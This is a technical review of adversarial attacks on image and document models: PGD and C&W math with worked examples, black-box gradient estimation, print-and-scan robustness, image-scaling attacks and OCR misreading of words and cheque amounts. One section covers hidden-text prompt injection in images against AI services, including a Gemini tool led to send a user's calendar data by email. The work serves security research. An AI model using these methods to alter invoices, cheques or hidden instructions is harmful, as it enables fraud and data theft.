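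Document collections contain wrong labels too. Larson and Leach estimate that about 10.5% of the labels in RVL-CDIP are wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Real errors might do less harm than Nakkiran's because they are less random. A mislabelled letter, for example, may well resemble a memo. The audit measured accuracy rather than resistance to attacks, but it would be easy to test the effect on resistance by retraining a model on corrected labels and attacking it.

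Engstrom and colleagues accept that flaws in a model can cause adversarial examples, and say they never meant to deny it. They claim only that fixing such flaws won't be enough as long as the data contain useful patterns that a small change can reverse. The relabelling experiment with the fixed rule supports this fairly well, at least for small photographs.

The formal definition of a non-robust feature has more serious problems. Nakkiran calls it vacuous, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh shows that adding a useless, fragile component to a robust feature can also produce a non-robust feature. Engstrom and colleagues concede that the definition allows this, but point out that a classifier trained on such mixtures would have failed their test.

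The faint patterns may also be more useful under some training methods than others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features lose most of their value in self-supervised learning, where a model learns from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts, while robust features keep theirs. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts for one type of training than to real properties of the images. Even without these shortcuts, however, encoders that learned from robust features through self-supervised learning were still largely non-robust.

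### Why robust learning may need more data

A developer who wants a robust classifier may need many more labelled pages. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that, in a simple data model, robust learning can require far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training algorithm or type of model. They found a similar gap on standard image collections.

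The 10,000 faint features help to explain why. Suppose the developer doesn't know their means, estimates each from labelled examples and uses the estimates as weights. The estimates contain random errors, which largely cancel on ordinary inputs. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the sign of every shift, so each weight helps him, including those that are mostly error. For a shift of 0.01 per feature, the calculation gives:

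| Labelled examples | Correct on unchanged inputs | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 97% |

With 100 examples, the classifier performs decently in an ordinary test but little better than chance under attack. These figures apply only to this simple method, while the proof by Schmidt and colleagues covers every method in their data model. Ilyas and colleagues give a complementary reason, which is that robust training discards the non-robust features, so each example carries less usable information.

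Some of the extra data does not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into one part for wrong answers and another for answers that change when the input is perturbed. Measuring the second part requires no labels, and training on extra unlabelled images improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A company could in principle use an archive of unsorted invoices in the same way.

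More data won't necessarily close the gap in ordinary accuracy between robust and standard models. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved for two simple data models that more data can widen the gap before narrowing it. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) presents cases in which more training data make a robust model less accurate on unchanged inputs.

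### Accuracy against robustness

Making models more robust has usually reduced their accuracy somewhat on unchanged inputs. In Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unchanged photographs from 95.3% to 90.8%, but raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 70.9% when perturbations were limited to an L2 norm of 0.5. A company that receives few manipulated invoices might not find that tradeoff worthwhile.

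*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that image classifiers do not inherently have to lose accuracy to become robust. In standard datasets, images from different categories are far enough apart that no allowed perturbation could turn one into the other. A classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust on these datasets if it gave the same answer for an image and every allowed perturbation of it. The paper attributes the observed loss of accuracy to current training methods.

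This is good evidence against a strict trade-off on those test sets, but separation between examples can't show whether the trade-off exists for new images. In the model with 10,000 faint features, two inputs with opposite labels typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, far more than a shift of 0.06 could close. Any finite set of test inputs would therefore look well separated, even though no classifier can be both 99% accurate and robust on new ones. The paper acknowledges that its results don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness over the whole distribution.

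Ilyas and colleagues also describe a task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one. Accuracy and robustness therefore trade off in some data models but not in others, and nobody has established which kind a collection of invoices resembles.

### Superposition

Two papers from 2025 look for the cause in how a network stores features. A layer with 20 units has room for 20 features at right angles to one another. Networks can store many more by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The price is interference. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature *i* and $a_i$ its strength, the network reads feature *j* as

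$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

where *h* is the layer's activity. On ordinary inputs most features are absent, so the sum stays small. Suppose the "invoice" direction has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 100 unrelated features. Activating one of them at strength 0.1 adds only 0.005 to the reading, but activating all 100 adds 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 units. Networks that represented more features were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the number of features represented.

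Superposition can't be measured directly in a full-size image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18 with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. In the network's last stage, PGD attacks raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

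They couldn't think of another explanation for the more accurate rebuilding, but one follows from Ilyas and colleagues' account. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, fewer features are left to rebuild, whether or not interference made the network vulnerable.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more modest claim that superposition is sufficient for the weakness but not necessary. Their toy network picks the category with the most evidence in the input. When it had as many internal dimensions as categories, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, attacks worked, and the perturbations closely matched those predicted from how the features overlapped (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match).

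They then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, and used the overlaps to predict how an attack would affect the categories not involved in it. The predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each category. Attacks still succeeded against the classifiers with ten dimensions, so interference in that layer explains little of their weakness.

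The relabelling experiment is consistent with both papers. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain overlapping combinations of useful features, from which a new model can learn. Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of patterns in the data, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how the network stores it. But Stevinson and colleagues also found that correlations in the data affect how features overlap, so the two accounts are partly compatible.

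The toy models don't show which explanation is right, because each includes only one of the two causes. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, the label follows exactly from the evidence, so there are no faint cues to exploit. The model with 10,000 faint features has no hidden layer, so it doesn't pack features together. A larger network with room for every feature would remove the weakness in Stevinson and colleagues' task, but its accuracy on the 10,000 faint features would still fall from 99.9% to 0.1% if it used their average.

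## How a perturbation is computed, and what scanning and compression do to it

Whatever makes a model fragile, an attacker who has its weights can find a harmful change from the gradient alone. The one-step method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used to test the linear explanation, moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

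The sign function turns each slope into +1 or −1, so a pixel with a gentle slope moves as far as one with a steep slope. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the output he wants and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

These slopes are exact only at the original image, and they can change along the way. PGD therefore takes smaller steps of size *α* and computes the gradient again after each one:

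$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection Π enforces the budget. If a pixel's value differs from the original by more than *ε*, Π moves it back to the limit. It also keeps every pixel value between 0 and 255.

### A two-step example

Take an image of three pixels with brightness 253, 120 and 60, a budget of 8 levels and a step size of 5. Write $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ for the changes to the pixels, and suppose the logit for "office supplies" exceeds the logit for "travel" by

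$$g = 1 - 0.02\,d_1 + 0.04\,d_2 - 0.01\,d_3 - 0.05\,\max(0,\, -2d_2 - d_3 - 2)$$

The last term is a ReLU unit, which is off for the original image. With only two categories, the loss rises whenever the gap *g* falls, so the attacker moves each pixel in the direction that lowers *g*.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 253 | 120 | 60 | 1.00 |
| PGD after one step of 5 | 255 | 115 | 65 | 0.56 |
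| PGD after two steps of 5 | 255 | 112 | 60 | −0.06 |
| One-step method, step of 8 | 255 | 112 | 68 | 0.26 |

In the first PGD step, the attacker brightens pixels 1 and 3 and darkens pixel 2. Pixel 1 would reach 258, so the projection stops it at 255. These changes switch on the ReLU unit, which reverses the slope for pixel 3, so the attacker darkens that pixel in the second step. Pixel 2 would now be 10 levels below its original value, so the projection moves it back to 112. The gap is now negative, so the software files the invoice under travel. The one-step method fails with the same budget because it moves pixel 3 the wrong way.

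An attacker can stop as soon as the output changes, but a third step would widen the lead of "travel" from 0.06 to 0.26 within the same budget. With a wider lead, the changed output is more likely to persist if later processing damages the perturbation.

The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) method has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change that works, by minimising the size of the change plus a penalty *F* that is high as long as the model still gives the right answer:

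$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,F(x + \delta)$$

The steps in the example are whole numbers. Models compute with fractions, but an ordinary image file stores only whole brightness levels. Suppose an attacker changes every pixel of a 1,024 by 768 page by 0.4 levels. In the single linear unit with typical weights, this would shift the score by 1.39, enough to reverse a gap of 1.0, but saving the file would round every change to zero. The attacker could get the same shift by changing 40% of the pixels by one full level, so rounding offers little defence against someone who allows for it.

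### Token sequences and patches

For generated text, the loss adds up over the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ of the answer:

$$L(x, y) = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

In an untargeted attack, the attacker raises this loss for the correct answer until at least one token changes. In a targeted attack, he lowers it for the answer he wants. At each position, he gives the model the earlier tokens of that answer, even if the model would not have produced them. Pintore and colleagues designed their own loss for questions about documents, but the principle is similar.

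Suppose the page shows 1,250.00 and the attacker wants the model to read 7,250.00, which it splits into "7", ",250" and ".00". The last two tokens are already likely because they are printed on the page. If the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.001, 0.95 and 0.98, the losses are 6.91, 0.05 and 0.02, so the optimization mostly works on the first digit. The other two losses penalize changes that would make the model misread the rest of the amount.

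An attack can reach a low loss and still fail. If "7" reaches a probability of 0.45 while "1" still has 0.50, the total loss has fallen from 6.98 to 0.87, but the model still returns 1,250.00. The attacker therefore has to check the output before stopping.

A patch attack limits the change to one area, such as a logo or a stamp. The attacker multiplies the perturbation by a mask *m*, which is 1 inside the area and 0 everywhere else:

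$$x' = x + m \odot \delta$$

The symbol ⊙ means that each pixel's change is multiplied by its own mask value. The rest of the calculation stays the same, but the budget is usually larger because the patch is visible anyway. On the 1,024 by 768 page, a stamp of 100 by 100 pixels covers 1.3% of the image. In the same linear unit, changing the stamp's pixels by up to 96 levels can shift the score by 4.2, while changing every pixel on the page by up to 8 levels can shift it by 27.8. Either shift would reverse a gap of 1.0. The linear figure is only a rough guide, because a real model's score may depend little on the corner where the stamp sits.

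### Estimating the slope without the weights

An attacker who can only see outputs can still estimate a slope by submitting two slightly different images. Sun and colleagues do this for DeepSeek-OCR, treating it as a service that returns nothing but text. They draw a random pattern *u* that covers every pixel, add a little of it to the page for one query and subtract the same amount for another. With *q* random patterns, the estimated gradient is

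$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{L(x + h u_i) - L(x - h u_i)}{2h}\; u_i$$

where *h* sets the strength of the patterns. For an untargeted attack, *L* is the similarity between the new transcription and the original one, and the attacker wants to lower it. If adding a pattern at a strength of 2 levels gives a similarity of 0.90 and subtracting it gives 0.94, the slope is −0.01 per level, so the attacker moves the page a little in the direction of that pattern.

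Each pattern takes two queries, so a step with *q* patterns takes 2*q*. Testing the pixels of a 1,024 by 768 greyscale page one at a time would take about 1.6 million queries. Sun and colleagues used four patterns per step, plus one query to check the result, for at most 20 steps. Including the first query on the clean page, the limit was 181 queries.

The number of queries per step doesn't depend on the size of the image, but the estimate gets less accurate as the image grows. With *q* patterns and *n* pixels, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about $\sqrt{q/n}$, where 1 would be a perfect match. For four patterns and this page, it is about 0.002. A larger page will therefore probably need more steps or more patterns per step.

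When the model outputs text, both images may produce exactly the same transcription. The difference is then zero, and the attacker learns nothing from the two queries. A very small *h* makes this more likely, since rounding and JPEG compression may erase the difference between the images before they reach the model. Sun and colleagues considered strengths of up to 4 levels for this reason.

None of the nine pages completed with a budget of 8 levels reached the threshold for success, a similarity of 0.05 or less. The pilot was unfinished, and more queries might produce better results, but it suggests that an attacker who sees only text has a much harder job than one with gradients.

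### What happens to the file on its way to the model

A supplier controls the file they send, but usually not how the customer's software processes it. Each processing step removes a different kind of perturbation.

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from smooth gradients to fine checkerboards. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, using the coarsest rounding for the finest patterns. Suppose an attacker adds a checkerboard of +2 and −2 levels to evenly grey paper. With the standard rounding table, JPEG at quality 75 would erase it completely, but at quality 95 most of it would survive. A smooth change of the same strength is more likely to survive at either setting. Sun and colleagues point out that JPEG can also enlarge the change to an individual pixel, so a perturbation that was within the budget before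 compression may exceed it afterward. Researchers have tested JPEG as a defence for document classifiers, but an attacker can account for the compression when computing the perturbation.

Resizing has a similar effect if the software averages neighbouring pixels. When it halves the width and height, each new pixel is the average of four old ones, and the +2 and −2 of a checkerboard cancel. Changes with the same sign across all four pixels survive in full. An attacker who knows the final size can compute the perturbation at that size and enlarge it.

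Conversion to black and white removes more of the perturbation. If the threshold is 128 and no pixel may change by more than 8 levels, only pixels within about 8 levels of the threshold can flip. Solid ink and blank paper come out unchanged, so the attack can flip mainly the grey pixels along the edges of letters. Attacks on black-and-white images often choose which pixels to flip greedily, one at a time.

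Printing and scanning introduce many small distortions. Printers imitate grey with tiny dots, ink spreads into the paper, and colours shift. The scanner adds blur and noise, and the sheet rarely lies straight. A rotation of 0.1 degrees moves one end of a 1,000-pixel line by 1.7 pixels, so a perturbation that relies on exact pixel positions no longer lines up with what the attacker computed. A supplier can avoid these distortions by emailing a digital file instead of posting a paper invoice.

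### Planning for the distortions

An attacker can compensate by optimising for many simulated distortions at once, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Instead of the loss on one image, he maximises the average loss over random distortions *T*:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_T\big[L(T(x + \delta),\, y)\big]$$

At each step the attacker draws perhaps ten distortions, such as small rotations and changes in brightness, computes a gradient through each and averages them. If a pixel change helps the attack at one alignment and hurts it at another, its gradients largely cancel. The changes that remain help under most of the distortions, and they tend to be broader and stronger. Rounding and black-and-white conversion have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker has to use an approximation for them.

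In *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images* (2025), Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues tested EOT on a forensic classifier that helps detect forged documents by identifying which printer produced a page. They scanned images printed on a Kyocera laser printer, perturbed the scans using the classifier's weights, printed them on the same Kyocera and scanned them again. The attack counted as a success if the classifier no longer named that printer. This test is unusually hard because the second printing restores the traces the attacker wants to hide.

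The classifier examines ten patches of each image, chosen for their high signal energy, and takes a majority vote. Its developers had already retrained it on reprinted images because reprinting alone could fool the earlier version. Before the attack, it identified the printer correctly for all 20 test documents.

Purnekar and colleagues compared three versions of an iterative signed-gradient attack similar to PGD. The first ignored printing. The second used EOT with ordinary distortions such as rotation, zoom and brightness changes. The third added two neural networks that imitate the printer and scanner, trained on patches from 100 printed images. The typical changes in the table are calculated from the signal-to-noise ratios in the paper.

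| Attack | Typical change per pixel | Patches fooled before reprinting | Patches fooled after reprinting | Documents fooled after reprinting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulated distortions | 4 levels | 100% | 27% | 2 of 20 |
| EOT with ordinary distortions | 25 levels | 96% | 75% | 5 of 20 |
| EOT with simulated printing and scanning | 56 levels | 100% | 86% | 14 of 20 |

The C&W versions followed the same pattern, fooling 2, 4 and 13 documents. The patch figures cover every patch the classifier got right before the attack, but its vote uses only ten high-energy patches, which were harder to fool. That is why EOT with ordinary distortions fooled three-quarters of those patches but only a quarter of the documents.

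The increase from 5 documents to 14 can't be attributed to the simulator alone, because Purnekar and colleagues also raised the maximum change per pixel from 0.15 to 0.4 of the full brightness range and didn't test both versions at the same budget. A typical change of 56 levels is probably visible. They also give no figure for unaltered images that went through the printer twice, so reprinting alone may explain some of the successes, especially the two in the first row.

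In a second experiment, they tried to hide licence plates from a detector, using a mask to keep the change inside the plate. They printed the pictures and photographed the prints lying flat on a table. Ordinary EOT fooled the detector in 19 of 20 digital images, and 11 of those 19 still worked after printing. With the simulator, 14 of 19 still worked. The simulator version again had a larger budget, and a difference of three pictures could easily be chance.

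A perturbation can survive printing and scanning, at least when the attacker has the model's weights and a good imitation of the equipment. All the results come from one printer, and the printer classifier was trained on photographs of faces. Large areas of a photograph are neither black nor white, which gives an attacker much more room to alter pixels than a page of text does. Neither experiment required the attack to produce a specific wrong answer, such as a different amount on an invoice.

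### Changes that appear only after downsizing

Image-scaling attacks turn the resizing step to the attacker's advantage. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, made large pictures that looked like sheep to a person but became pictures of a wolf when software reduced them to the model's input size. For an original image *S* and a hidden image *T*, the attacker solves

$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\text{scale}(S + \Delta) - T\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

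Here *ε* limits how far the reduced image may differ from *T*, not how much the attacker may change *S*. This problem does not involve the model's gradient. The model correctly recognises the wolf in the small image, and a person looking at that image would also see a wolf. A classifier that resisted every ordinary perturbation would therefore be just as easy to fool in this way.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the weakness to pixels that the resizing software never looks at. Suppose it reduces the width and height by a factor *β*, and computes each new pixel from a window *σ* pixels wide. The share of the original pixels that affect the result is then at most

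$$r \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}$$

The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, has a window of 1 and copies one pixel for each output pixel. If the image shrinks by a factor of four in each dimension, at most 1/16 of its pixels affect the output, and the attacker can leave the rest untouched. Bilinear scaling averages nearby pixels, and in the OpenCV and TensorFlow libraries its window is 2, so up to a quarter of the pixels affect the output. The Pillow library widens its bilinear window as the image shrinks more, so every pixel affects the output. Area scaling has the same advantage because it averages all the pixels in each region.

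Quiring and colleagues asked 36 people to look for the hidden image. Once the reduction exceeded a factor of five, participants missed most of the attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow. They always noticed the attacks on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, because the attacker had to change so many pixels that the hidden image showed through.

Xiao and colleagues also tested commercial image-recognition services, after inferring each service's resizing settings from its outputs on test images. They hid a sheep in each of 935 pictures of other things. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every picture as a sheep or goat, and Microsoft Azure tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with confidence above 0.9. All four companies acknowledged the problem at the time, but the results are now seven years old.

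Changes are harder to hide in documents than in photographs. Xiao and colleagues note that a black image is very hard to hide in a white one because the dark dots are visible. If nearest-neighbour scaling shrinks the image by a factor of four, an attacker who wants to turn a 1 into a 7 would have to blacken one in every 16 pixels in the area of the extra stroke. A person would see a faint dotted stroke with an average brightness of about 239 out of 255, which might pass for dirt.

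Invoice software also can't shrink a page very far without losing the text. For 8-point type to stay above Microsoft's minimum text height after a fivefold reduction, the supplier would have to send the page at about 750 dots per inch, an unusually high resolution for an invoice. Xiao and colleagues suggest a different fraud, in which two parties open the same scanned contract at different sizes and see different terms, but they didn't test it.

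### Scaling attacks on current AI services

More recent scaling attacks hide written instructions in images. If a model follows text in an image, the attacker doesn't need to fool a classifier. Trail of Bits, a security company, demonstrated such attacks in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) on several products, including Google's Gemini command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and the Genspark agent. In the command-line example, a user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, and the hidden text made the tool send the user's calendar data to an outside email address.

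That example relied on a configuration that approved such actions without asking the user. The company hid its text in large dark areas, which most invoices don't have, and published no success rates. It recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, and showing users exactly what the model receives.

In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) report much higher success than their evidence can support. They repeatedly adjusted images based on Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and counted 87 or 91 successes in 100 trials, depending on the search method. The trials used only 20 images, and the abstract gives a different success rate, 84.5%. The paper also lists an average of about 12 model calls per trial for a method that averaged 23 rounds, although each round requires a call.

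A larger test suggests that the effect depends heavily on how far the image shrinks. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create 300 textured scenes with hidden instructions, rather than altering existing pictures. An attack counted as successful if a model missed the hidden text at 512 by 512 pixels but reported it after the researchers shrank the image. They used one open model, Qwen2.5-VL, to select training images, then tested four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

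| Reduced size | Average success on the four models |
|---|---|
| 64 by 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 by 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 by 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 by 336 | 5.60% |

When Zhao and colleagues placed the images on web pages, an agent based on Gemini 3 Flash noticed hidden instructions in 68% of cases but usually didn't obey them. It took a harmful action in only 4% of cases, compared with 2.3% for the baseline.

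In a separate test on Qwen2.5-VL, JPEG compression and blurring barely affected these attacks, which still succeeded 67% to 69% of the time. This makes sense because JPEG mainly removes fine detail, and the hidden letters are coarse enough to survive an eightfold reduction. Checking whether text appeared only in reduced copies of an image worked better, lowering the success rate from 61% to 24%. The check still lowered it from 42.5% to 15% when the attacker trained against the check, though that test used only 40 images.

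The setting with the highest success rate is the least realistic for documents. An image 64 pixels high fits at most five lines of 12-pixel text, so software that shrank a whole invoice to that size couldn't read the text.

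## Changing the digits and words that text recognition returns

Early attacks on text recognition targeted words. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) made the open-source OCR program Tesseract replace chosen words with their antonyms, so that it read an image of "hire" as "fire". They had Tesseract's weights, which anyone can download.

The version they attacked doesn't classify one character at a time. A neural network moves along a line of text and, at each position, gives a probability to every character and to a blank. The program then merges repeated characters and drops the blanks, so c, a, a, blank, t, t becomes "cat". Several sequences can produce the same text, and the probability of a text *t* is the sum over all the sequences *a* that produce it:

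$$p(t \mid x) = \sum_{a \to t}\; \prod_i p_i(a_i \mid x)$$

Suppose a narrow image has two positions, and at each the network gives "7" a probability of 0.6, the blank 0.3 and "1" 0.1. A single 7 can come from 7 and 7, from 7 and a blank, or from a blank and 7, so its probability is 0.36 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.72. An attacker therefore doesn't have to choose the exact position of the new character, but the rest of the line must also match the intended text, including its length.

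Song and Shmatikov computed the changes with a method similar to C&W. They chose 120 pairs of antonyms with similar spelling, such as "presence" and "absence", and rendered them in four typefaces, each in regular, bold, italic and bold italic. On average across the 16 styles, Tesseract returned the chosen antonym for 93% of the words. The rate was 79% in regular Courier and 97% in the three most vulnerable styles.

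The paper also includes attacks on whole documents, using emails from a public collection of Hillary Clinton's correspondence. In one email, Tesseract read the date of a dinner as Thursday, May 21 instead of Tuesday, May 19, "5 minutes" as "50 minutes" and the sender's name as Jerry instead of Terry. The new weekday had to match the new date, or a reader might have noticed the error. In another email, changing "increase" to "decrease" in two places reversed a statement about American troop numbers. These are individual examples, and the paper gives no success rate for changing facts in whole documents.

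An attacker who wants to change the same word in another document has to compute the perturbation again, because the network's response to a word depends on the words around it.

### Effects on later text analysis

Many companies pass recognised text to another program, which may sort it or classify its tone. An attacker who only wants to fool that program doesn't need the text to make sense. Song and Shmatikov searched for similar-looking replacement words that would change the second program's output, then perturbed the image so that Tesseract returned those words.

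The test used 250 film reviews from each of two collections, all of which a classifier had correctly judged as positive or not. On the text that Tesseract extracted from the perturbed images, the classifier's accuracy fell to 5% for the first collection and 0% for the second. Replacing 1% to 2% of the words was enough in the second collection, but producing very confident wrong answers in the first required replacing about 30%.

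In a similar test with news messages on four topics, Tesseract returned the text the attacker wanted 84.8% of the time, and the classifier assigned 86.3% of the texts to the attacker's chosen topic. These image tests used only texts where replacing the words had already worked, so the figures measure how well the attack gets through OCR, not how often it would succeed on an arbitrary document.

### Print, noise and watermarks

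Printed text was much harder to attack than digital images. To make a change survive printing and scanning, Song and Shmatikov optimised it over different scalings until the loss was very low. Text recognition returned "inferiority" for one printed image of "superiority", but the perturbation was about five times as large as in the digital examples and looked visibly noisy.

Tesseract often returns nothing for an image it treats as too noisy. In a test on 500 word images, the rejection rate rose with perturbation size. Changes strong enough to remain after scanning were therefore usually strong enough to trigger a rejection, which would at least give a company a missing value to investigate instead of a wrong one.

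Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, addressed the visibility problem by confining the changes to the letters of a watermark. Readers are used to ignoring watermarks, but grey speckles on white paper look suspicious. They attacked a Chinese OCR model that distinguishes 5,989 characters, again using its weights, and allowed changes of up to 51 brightness levels. They aimed to make the model read one character in each of 158 sentences as a similar-looking character of opposite meaning.

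They then gave the same images to Tesseract without adapting them.

| Where the changes were | Chosen text, original model | Any misreading, original model | Chosen text, Tesseract | Any misreading, Tesseract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 92.4% | 93.7% | 19.6% | 84.2% |
| Inside the watermark | 60.8% | 61.4% | 19.0% | 88.0% |
| Along the edges of characters | 87.3% | 88.0% | 19.6% | 83.5% |
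| Plain watermark, not optimised | – | 37.9% | – | 17.1% |

The plain watermark in the last row, which serves as a control, made the original model misread more than a third of the sentences without any optimisation, so some of the 61.4% in the second row may come simply from the presence of a watermark. The 60.8% is better evidence of the optimisation's effect, because a plain watermark is unlikely to produce the attacker's chosen sentence by accident.

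For Tesseract, the optimised changes did far more damage than the plain watermark. This doesn't prove that the changes exploited a weakness the two models share, because Chen and Xu didn't test random noise of the same strength, and they acknowledge that Tesseract may simply handle noise badly. Their targeted attacks on Tesseract also succeeded on 30 or 31 of the 158 sentences for all three placements. Perhaps the same sentences succeeded each time because they contained characters that Tesseract confuses easily.

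The watermark remained fairly effective under heavy JPEG compression. At quality 20, its targeted success rate on the original model fell from 60.8% to 46.2%, while the rate for changes spread over the whole image fell from 92.4% to 38.6%. A median blur reduced all targeted rates to under 3%, but at least 95% of the sentences then contained errors, so blurring wouldn't be much use to a company that needs the text.

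Chen and Xu also showed two realistic examples. The model read the driving licence number NHL12506717 as NAL12505717, and it misread several figures in a paragraph from a Chinese company's annual report.

### Flipping pixels in black-and-white text

Song and Shmatikov's images didn't work on OCRopus, another OCR program, because it converts the page to black and white, which removed almost all of the perturbation.

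Balkanski and colleagues therefore designed an attack for images that are already black and white. It needs no weights, but the model has to return a confidence score with each reading. For every candidate pixel *p*, the attacker flips it, queries the model and records how far the confidence in the correct reading *y* falls:

$$g_p = F(x)_y - F(x \text{ with pixel } p \text{ flipped})_y$$

The attacker keeps the flip that lowers the confidence most, undoes the others and starts again from the new image. If the confidence is 0.90 and flipping three pixels separately gives 0.88, 0.71 and 0.93, the attacker keeps the second flip. The search is greedy because the attacker takes the best single step each time and never reconsiders an earlier one.

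In this simple form the attack leaves isolated dots that are easy to see, and it needs a great many queries. Balkanski and colleagues made two changes:

- They flip only pixels on the border between black and white, where at least one of the eight neighbouring pixels has the opposite colour. A flip there makes the edge of a letter slightly rougher instead of leaving a speck on clean paper. The attack needs a few more flips as a result.
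- They first test the neighbours of the last flipped pixel and any pixels that caused a large drop in the previous round. If one of them lowers the confidence by at least 0.1, they flip it without testing the rest. In a word with 300 border pixels, this could reduce a round from 300 queries to about a dozen.

The second change works because useful pixels tend to lie close together and to stay useful from one round to the next. The researchers mapped how flipping each pixel affected Tesseract's reading of "idle". Most flips raised its confidence in the correct word, but after five well-chosen flips it returned "die".

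Choosing pixels at random is much less effective. One attack on handwritten amounts from real cheques tried random pixels and kept any flip that lowered the model's confidence. It succeeded less than 20% of the time because it spread its flips over several digits instead of concentrating on one.

The Tesseract test used 100 four-letter English words, printed in small black Arial type on white, that the program had read correctly. The attack succeeded only if Tesseract returned a different dictionary word, so reading "one" as "oe" didn't count. Flipping a single pixel was enough for about half of the images. By the end of the attack, Tesseract misread 76 of the 100 words, including "race" as "rate", "punt" as "pant" and "full" as "fall".

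A single pixel matters more in these images than on a good scan, because strokes in type this small are probably only a pixel or two wide, so flipping one pixel can close a gap or break a line. The words also appeared alone, without a surrounding sentence that might have helped the program read them correctly. Still, people would have no trouble reading them, and printed text in a standard font should be about the easiest material for an OCR program.

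### The cheque test

The same paper has the most direct evidence of financial risk. Balkanski and colleagues licensed cheque-reading software from companies that supply major US banks. A cheque states its amount in numerals and in words, and the software reads each with a separate model. It flags the cheque if the readings differ, so an attacker has to make both models return the same wrong amount.

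On an unaltered cheque, both models usually assign nearly all their confidence to the correct amount, so the researchers began with an untargeted attack on each model to reduce that confidence. They then took the lower of the two models' confidence scores for each wrong amount and chose the amount for which this was highest. Suppose the numerals model gives 407 a score of 0.30 and 701 a score of 0.20, while the words model gives them 0.01 and 0.15. The lower scores are 0.01 for 407 and 0.15 for 701, so 701 is the better target. Finally, they ran a targeted attack on each model to make it return the chosen amount.

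The attack worked on 19 of 111 cheques (17.1%). Both models read one $401 cheque as $701, with at least 80% confidence. Other amounts changed from $562 to $862 and from $72 to $92. The success rate was far below the nearly 100% that the attack reached on single-digit classifiers. The researchers attribute the difficulty to the two independent readings, although each commercial model may also have been harder to fool on its own.

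Banks can also flag cheques that the software reads with low confidence. Balkanski and colleagues counted a misreading as high-confidence if both models gave the wrong amount a confidence of at least 50%, and report that 76.5% of the successes met this standard. That share is impossible with 19 successes (14 would be 73.7% and 15 would be 78.9%) but matches 13 out of 17, so the paper may have left out two cheques or contain an error. Either way, roughly 12% to 14% of all the cheques were misread with high confidence. A bank with a stricter threshold would catch some of these.

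In the high-confidence successes, the attack flipped an average of only 12 pixels in the numerals and 15 in the words, on images about 1,000 pixels wide. But it took 1,615 queries to the numerals model and 8,757 to the words model, more than 10,000 for one cheque. The researchers could run the attack because they had their own copy of the software and could see its confidence scores. A bank customer can't see those scores or deposit the same cheque 10,000 times.

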